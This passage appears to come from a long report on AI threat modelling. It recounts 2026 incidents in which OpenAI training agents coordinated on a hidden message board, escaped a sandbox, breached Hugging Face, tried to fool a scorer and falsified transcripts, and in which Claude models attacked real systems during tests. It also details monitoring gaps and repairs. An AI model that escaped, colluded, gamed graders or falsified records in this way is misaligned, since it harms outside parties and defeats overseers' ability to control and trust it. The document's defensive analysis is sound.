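People had noticed the problem by about the end of May, and the June alarm worked as intended. The loop failed at the step after detection. The May sighting was an incident and should have triggered a review of the threat model, but OpenAI says that even in early July the importance of the message board was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. Fifty-five days passed between the first internet access in May and the link with Hugging Face.

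The delay also made the attacker more capable, because OpenAI was still training the model behind most of the attack while the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI later reviewed the model's training and found that agents sometimes earned rewards for probing their surroundings, and that such probing became more common.

### The repair that lasted two days

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed a login shared by many agents, blocked the routes they had used, and restricted the requests they could make to the package service. Three attempts to reach the internet failed on 6 July, but an agent succeeded early on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. The agents then used a previously unknown weakness to get further, and set up a new message board.

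The July repair may have stopped the original attack, but OpenAI's account of those days mentions no adaptive test or test with unseen variants, and a team needs both before it closes a finding. The agents then adapted their attack to the rebuilt service while it was live, and got through. OpenAI would have had a fair chance of finding a way through first if it had set the same model to attack the service under supervision for a few days, although a small test might have missed what a huge number of agents found.

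The repair also left the model unchanged. Agents trained while the first message board existed soon found another way to pass notes, so closing one channel had not removed their tendency to look for others.

### A new assumption about attackers

OpenAI concludes that organisations should stop assuming in their threat models that a skilled attack needs constant human direction, moves one step at a time, or is limited by how much a few people can keep track of. Agents can work for days, share what they find, and combine weaknesses that look minor when reviewed separately.

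Sharing changes the arithmetic of an attack tree. With the allow-list in place, the example assistant leaks on 0.4% of hostile emails, so an attacker needs 250 on average. That figure assumes that every email starts from nothing and has to beat all the controls at once. Suppose instead that attackers can see which step stopped them, solve one step at a time, and reuse whatever worked. The average number of attempts is then the sum of the averages for each step:

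1/0.10 + 1/0.80 + 1/0.05 ≈ 31

The 31 attempts include about 10 for the filter, one or two for the model and 20 for the user. An outsider who only sends emails gets little of this feedback, so the assistant's figure is probably closer to 250. But the agents in OpenAI's sandboxes could see how each attempt went and read each other's notes. A team should therefore be wary of a low value at the root that comes from multiplying several moderate values.

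### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI first shut ExploitGym down and removed the package service from its research environment. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack. Its longer plan, as of August, had four main parts:

- **Security.** Risky code runs in stronger sandboxes, with two separate layers of network control, so that one broken layer doesn't open the way out. For regular automated security testing, OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to search for weaknesses and to check that important controls still hold.
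- **Monitoring.** Software reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, along with its actions. Staff who get an alert have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the work.
- **Alignment.** OpenAI is changing its training to discourage cheating and other unsafe behaviour, and it is extending its tests of behaviour to models that it uses only internally.
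- **Incident response.** OpenAI is writing rules for which kinds of behaviour staff must report, who responds, and who may stop a run.

The automated testing comes closest to the loop. OpenAI argues that checking a security guarantee once is not enough, because several unrelated changes made over days or weeks can together create a gap. It wants AI red teamers to keep trying to break each guarantee. In August this was still mostly a plan, and existing security teams were doing the first assessments.

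The 30-minute rule is the most direct answer to what went wrong in June, because on-call staff now need a reason to let a run continue, rather than a reason to stop it. The rule's survival will depend on the number of false alarms, which OpenAI doesn't report. If most alerts are harmless, staff will be under pressure to clear them quickly.

OpenAI has tested some of these repairs on past events. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get, models became over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. Both results are encouraging, but the monitoring result is in effect from a static test, so it cannot show how well the monitoring would work on a model that reasons or behaves differently. An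 earlier alert also would not have helped if the person who received it had again let the run continue.

### What outside investigators found

OpenAI let three researchers examine the incident on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents were on the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

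OpenAI says the agents went to Hugging Face to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Taking out the impossible tasks might have removed that motive, but hiding the solutions better would not have.

They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the records its graders and monitors see. Even so, a team that relies on transcripts as evidence should store a copy where the model under test cannot reach it.

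The account of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, including the warnings they missed, comes from OpenAI alone. A company has little reason to invent warnings that it ignored, but this investigation does not confirm them. It did not cover the incidents during training or OpenAI's planned repairs, and the researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication. They also had so much material that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

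### Anthropic's open test environments

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and it later found a fourth. All the incidents happened during evaluations that an outside partner had built. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open, so the models did not need to escape from the test environments.

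The results varied, according to a later assessment (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried and failed to abandon its task, then broke into third-party systems.

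Anthropic had assumed that the environments were sealed. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company was relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration. A presence check would have exposed the mistake. In this check, a script inside the environment tries to open an outside web page before each run, and the run starts only if the attempt fails. The same check would probably have passed at OpenAI, where direct access was blocked and only an adaptive test could have found the indirect route.

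The earliest incident dates from January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. Staff came across that set while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

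Nobody outside Anthropic and the firm Irregular knows whether there were earlier warnings. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether anyone at either company had seen unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July. He said in a follow-up letter that Anthropic's reply did not address the question.

Routine monitoring had little chance of finding the problem. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents behind Anthropic's raised risk rating all happened in traffic of which its monitor checked only 0.2%. The three incidents first reported involved six runs. If the monitor picked whole runs at random, the chance of its seeing at least one of the six was

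1 − (1 − 0.002)^6 ≈ 0.012

or about 1%. The chance would be higher if it sampled single exchanges, since each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Sampling is good at finding common problems and poor at finding rare, severe ones.

Anthropic had been working hard on security at the time. From April it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and it had begun blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by third parties. Its threat model covered only its own systems, although its models were also running on other organizations' systems.

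### A first diagnosis that changed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It has since withdrawn part of that explanation. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and added stronger hints that the internet was real, it mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames two faults in the models as well as the open network. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

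An outside test shows that closing the network would not have been enough without changing the models, though Anthropic might have stopped there if it had kept to its first diagnosis. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in the test, so there was no sandbox to repair. According to ai.rud.is, the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models between 25 and 28 July. In ten runs, or about 8%, a model took unauthorised action against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute reported this on 4 August, a week after the last run.

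### Anthropic's repairs and tests

Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models while it put new measures in place. A classifier now watches for attempts to leave the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside evaluators have to meet new requirements too:

- They check the network settings before every evaluation.
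- Under close supervision and without internet access, they let the model try to escape, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- They confirm that each task has a solution.
- They state the limits in the prompt as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains valid if the network turns out to be open, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead the model to doubt that anything it sees is real.

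Anthropic also added tests to its pre-release audits. One is a hacking exercise with a configuration mistake and no solution within the permitted scope, added because the company had never tested that combination. In a simulated copy of Anthropic's incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

The failure rate fell from 80% to 30%, which is progress, but 30% is still high for this behaviour. The figure is also hard to interpret, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

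Its tests of the monitors are more informative. The new blocking classifier reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents. Another monitor, which reads the chain of thought afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's written reasoning and repeated the model's mistake of treating the environment as a simulation. OpenAI's plan also relies on monitoring the chain of thought. Its monitors examine actions too, and may do better, but the company should test them on transcripts in which the model has reasoned its way to a false conclusion.

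METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to Anthropic's staff and further transcripts. It had not yet done so when Anthropic published its assessment, so the evidence for these repairs came from Anthropic itself.

### Putting the test environment in the threat model

A team can draw a separate attack tree for its tests, with "a test harms someone outside it" at the root. Three leaves joined by AND cover both cases:

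| Leaf | At OpenAI | At Anthropic | Check before the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment has a way out | A shared service had unknown weaknesses | The internet was open by mistake | Try to reach an outside address, then let a supervised model try to escape |
| The model uses it | Many tasks had no known solution | The prompt set no limits on where to look | Confirm that tasks are solvable and write the limits as instructions |
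| Nobody stops the run in time | Staff let the run continue | Anthropic reviewed only a sample, afterwards | Stage an escape and time how long it takes someone to end the run |

The last check, a drill that tests both the alarm and the people who respond to it, would have been the most useful one for OpenAI.

Tests of the mail assistant can also do harm, though it is far less dangerous than a model built for hacking research. In the joint test, the model obeyed 48 hostile emails. If the team had used a copy of a real mailbox and left the web connector live, the model could have sent somebody's private mail to real attackers, because stored attacks often contain the addresses their authors used. The team should fill the mailbox with invented mail, replace those addresses with ones it owns, and send all outgoing traffic to a dummy server. Before each batch, a presence check should confirm that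 nothing else is reachable.

The invented mail should still look real, and the dummy server should respond as a real site would, so that the model is less likely to recognise the test. The added realism of giving the model access to the real network would not justify the risk.

### What a better loop would have caught

Anthropic's case is simpler. Checking the network before each run takes almost no effort and would very likely have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

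With a better loop, OpenAI could have reopened the threat model in May, stopped the run on 27 June, or kept the hacking tests closed in July until a supervised attack on the rebuilt service had failed. The agents' later route used a weakness that nobody knew about, so no list of known attacks would have included it. But OpenAI could have acted on the warnings without knowing about the weakness, because it already knew that agents were using the service to get out.

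A person at OpenAI set aside a correct warning from its software, though the right warning is easier to pick out afterwards. A company that runs huge numbers of agents presumably sees many oddities, and OpenAI doesn't say how many other alarms its staff were handling. It does accept that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own process, where human reviewers had dismissed correct software warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms.

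Tests can measure only behaviour that somebody has thought to provoke, and some of this behaviour was new. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and a team drawing an attack tree in April had little reason to include it. By July there was more reason to, because agents had been leaving each other notes since 12 May. Anthropic had already described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness, but its audits did not reveal how severe they could become.

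Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The UK result supports them, since some tasks require internet access and can't be done in a sealed sandbox. Safety in those tasks depends on how the model behaves and how quickly someone can stop it. After Anthropic's repairs, its models still failed about 30% of the time in the company's own simulation.

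## Who runs the loop and whether it keeps pace

The incidents of 2026 showed that a warning achieves little unless somebody is responsible for acting on it. An organisation also needs enough testers to deal with one change before the next arrives.

### Autodesk's method

The design-software company Autodesk gives much of this work to its developers. Izar Tarandach, a co-author of the O'Reilly book on threat modelling, introduced the method there in 2018. He had started it at Dell EMC, where the teams were too many and too varied for one procedure to suit them all.

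Everyone on a team first helps build a baseline threat model. After that, developers ask whether each story, a short description of one piece of work, matters for security. They carry on as usual unless it does, in which case they either fix the problem and record it, or label the story as a possible finding. One or more curators review the labelled stories, maintain the official threat model and make sure findings get attention. Curators don't have to be technical leads, according to *Threat Model Every Story*, tl;dr sec's summary of one of Tarandach's talks.

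Developers get a checklist, ideally no longer than one double-sided sheet, to help them answer the question. It lists points to look into for each kind of work, so they read only the items that apply to their task. It gives no complete solutions because Tarandach wants developers to look for the answer that suits their own software.

Tarandach quotes one person who had never seen "a room of architects excited about threat modeling before", but others found the method too heavy or asked how they would know they had covered everything. He had trouble convincing teams that the lists were only a starting point, and he accepts that teams may still need security experts to teach them. The reviewer at tl;dr sec doubted that developers at a large company would keep their models up to date.

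According to GitHub's *How we threat model* (2020), the security team joins threat modelling sessions and notes weaknesses and possible repairs. As the sessions became more common, engineers began consulting the security team earlier, while still developing the system.

These are practitioners' accounts of their own programmes, not controlled comparisons. Tarandach's signs of success include developers asking where to find a threat model, which shows that they are interested but not that attacks have fallen. In its public copy of the method, Autodesk invites users to report their less successful cases as well as their successes, but by June 2025 nobody had updated that copy for three years.

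The method can miss changes to AI systems because developers ask the question when they pick up a story. Several of the triggers listed earlier, such as a supplier's model update, become stories only if somebody notices the change and writes one.

### Dividing the work

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists 15 families of security control, 11 of which recur at every stage from design to operation. Red teaming is one of them. RAND arranges the list by stage, so an organisation still has to decide who does the work each time. For the assistant, the division might be:

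| Who | Duties |
|---|---|
| Product team | Asks the security question of every story, runs the regression suite and makes repairs. Its curator maintains the attack tree and leaf records. |
| Security team | Runs adaptive tests, decides whether a finding can close, and checks a sample of the stories that developers thought harmless. |
| Model supplier | Tests the model against prompt injection, announces new versions in advance and repairs weaknesses in the model. |
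| Integration owner | Tracks the publisher, version and permissions of each tool, and who can write to each data source. Opens a story when any of these changes. |

Integration owner is the easiest role to leave unfilled, because a connector may need no attention once it works. Autodesk's *Secure Developer Checklist* warns that a product inherits the risks of any outside component it uses, and tells developers to include that component's data flows in their threat model.

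The product team shouldn't run the adaptive tests on its own release if it can avoid it. Its members know the system best and should brief the testers, but their deadline gives them a reason to stop testing early.

### What a deployer cannot test

An organisation that rents a model can attack it and count the successes, but some facts about the model usually stay with the supplier:

- whether the model trained on the attacks in the organisation's own test;
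- what the model's internal activity or full written reasoning would reveal about an attack that nearly worked;
- whether all the supplier's own filters are active for the organisation's traffic;
- how the next version will behave, until the supplier provides access to it.

The supplier's reports fill only part of this gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic and systemic risks, as US and EU legislation define them, and a leak from one company's mailboxes falls far below that level. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has to consider updating its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and must revise them if further training or new integrations raise the risk. An organisation that changes its own system 12 times a month will have made 72 changes in six months.

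Outside assessors can see more than customers can. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, who may get access to source code, training data and unfinished models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but argues it falls short of Sam Altman's promise of access equal to an employee's. Apollo Research, one of the four, can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. The first assessments cover models in training and internal use, so they won't supply a value for the assistant's "model obeys" leaf.

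The assistant's team can use its contract to ask for some of what it needs: notice of new versions, time to test them while the old one still runs, and prompt-injection results that include how many attempts the attacker had. Where the team can't get evidence, it should rely on limits in its own code.

### When a finding blocks a release

Synopsys, a chip-design software company that once had a software-security business, advised teams to put threat-modelling findings in the same queue as other work, and to stop everything for a serious one. Teams should agree in advance what counts as serious, because people judge a finding differently the day before a launch.

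The manager responsible for the assistant has accepted a leak rate of 0.004 per hostile email. The release rules could start from that figure:

| Open finding | Effect on the release | Who may grant an exception | Longest exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required control is missing or switched off | Blocks it | Nobody | None |
| The release would raise the root above 0.004 | Blocks it | A senior manager outside the product team, with the head of security | 14 days |
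| An affected leaf has no evidence for the new version | Blocks it | The head of security, for a small group of users | 7 days |
| A control misses its own limit, but the root stays within 0.004 | Allows it, with a date for the repair | The head of security, if the repair is late | 30 days |

Letting the calendar tool invite guests would fall under the second row, because it would open an unconfirmed route out and return the root to 0.08, 20 times what the manager accepted. The release has to wait until the confirmation step covers invitations.

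An exception applies to one version of the system, so it should end on its expiry date or when somebody changes the part it covers, whichever comes first. Software should then switch the feature off, because if the team only gets an email reminder, it will probably renew the exception every time.

The same rules can set the conditions for switching something back on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways existing tests hadn't covered. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

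### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety-critical industries have a history of using safety cases.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

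Bu Shuqing, writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the process would work:

- Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
- The senior reviewers include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
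- If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- If a new weakness could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI activates a plan to pause every run that depends on it.

Developers' safety policies already set conditions for halting work, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's proposal puts more of the burden on the people who want to continue. The rule about new weaknesses also makes approval temporary, much as a trigger makes a leaf's evidence out of date.

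The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI acknowledged that its requirements were slowing releases.

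Critics doubt that this is enough. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz would add board members and technical staff to the approvers, so that the power to stop a run isn't concentrated at one level of management. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects that companies under pressure to continue would make arguments that rest on unprincipled judgement and treat them as approval.

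A dissent report also depends on people feeling free to disagree. At about the time of the proposal, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety-case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, OpenAI accuses the three researchers of sharing sensitive information without following the proper procedures and denies dismissing staff for raising concerns.

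Westover's objection is weaker for the mail assistant because the claims about the assistant are narrow enough to test. For each release, its team could write a page that gives the claim ("no message leaves without the user's confirmation"), the evidence for each affected leaf, and an objection from someone outside the team. The page should also list the changes that would make the evidence outdated.

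### Four measures

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Share of leaves with current evidence | Leaves tested on the present version and within the age limit ÷ all leaves in the tree |
| Time from change to retest | Date the last required test finished − date the change took effect |
| Time from finding to verified repair | Date the finding met all the closing conditions − date of the first warning |
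| Share of repairs that later fail | Repairs that failed within 90 days of verification ÷ all repairs verified at least 90 days ago |

A team can game each of these measures, sometimes without meaning to.

The team can raise the share of leaves with current evidence by deleting a difficult leaf, splitting an easy one into five, or making three quick attempts at a leaf and recording it as tested today. The share can mislead even when the team does none of this. If three of the assistant's four leaves have current evidence, the share is 75%, but the fourth is the confirmation step, the most important value in the tree. The team should name the untested leaves next to the percentage.

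Time to retest looks short when the average leaves out changes that are still waiting. Suppose the team retests nine changes in two days each and leaves a tenth untested for 90 days. The average for the finished tests is two days. With the tenth included at its current age, the average is

(9 × 2 + 90) / 10 = 10.8 days

A team can also call a change minor so that it needs only the regression suite. If retest time is counted from when the team hears about a change, the retest of a model update will look quick even if nobody noticed the update for a month.

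A team can shorten its recorded repair time without fixing problems faster if it discusses a problem for a week before recording it, or closes the finding after a quick patch and opens a new one for the remaining work. Ten trivial repairs will also lower the average while a serious finding stays open, so the team should report the oldest serious finding separately.

The share of failed repairs is the easiest measure to game, since a team that never attacks its old repairs will record no failures. It should be reported with the number of repairs the team has retested and how hard the testers tried. If the team retests only ten repairs and none fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, by the formula for clean tests. The measure is most useful alongside the time to repair, because a team that closes findings too early will shorten its time to repair but, if it keeps testing,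 raise its share of failed repairs.

### When changes outrun the testers

Suppose the assistant's team makes 12 changes a month, and a quarter of them need a two-day adaptive test. The work takes

12 × 0.25 × 2 = 6 tester-days

If AI coding tools help the team make four times as many changes, testing takes 24 tester-days a month. A team with 20 available falls behind by four days, or two tests, each month. After six months it has 12 untested changes, which is more than a month's work. It could keep up with at most 40 changes a month, and only if they arrived evenly.

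If the release rules block untested changes, a shortage of testing capacity adds two releases to the queue each month, and the product team complains. Without such a rule, those two changes go into service untested, and perhaps nobody complains until something leaks.

The 24 days also leave out repairs. If a third of the 12 tests find a weakness, and each repair needs another two-day test, the total rises to 32. The table compares four remedies, using invented but plausible effects:

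| Remedy | Assumed effect | Tester-days before repairs | Tester-days with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24 | 32 |
| Automation | Each test takes 1.5 days | 18 | 24 |
| Fewer permissions | One change in six needs an adaptive test | 16 | 21 |
| Batched releases | Two changes share a three-day test, but repairs need their own | 18 | 26 |
| Slower change | 36 changes a month | 18 | 24 |

No remedy is enough alone, though each seems sufficient before the team counts the repairs. Automation and fewer permissions together would bring the total to 16.

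Automation suits repetitive work. Tarandach thinks software can draw diagrams, catch obvious problems and manage results, but not model a system or find really new threats. OpenAI has gone further, with teams of its strongest models continuously trying to escape from its sandboxes, according to its November account. A small team can automate part of its search for attacks, but it should keep some human testing, because in the competition described earlier people found attacks that the search program missed.

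Of the four, only removing permissions also limits the damage from an attack nobody has tested. If the assistant could draft mail but not send it, a change to its prompt could no longer cause a leak through sent mail, and one check of ordinary code would confirm that. Users would have to send their own messages, which will annoy some of them.

Batching lets the team test changes in combination, where AI systems often fail. When a batch fails, though, the team has to work out which change caused the failure. Urgent security repairs shouldn't wait for a batch.

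Slowing down needs no new tools, but it has a commercial cost. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and has since left, argues that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. A deployer has less control because it can postpone a supplier's new model only until the supplier retires the old one. Postponing may also leave the deployer using the less safe model.
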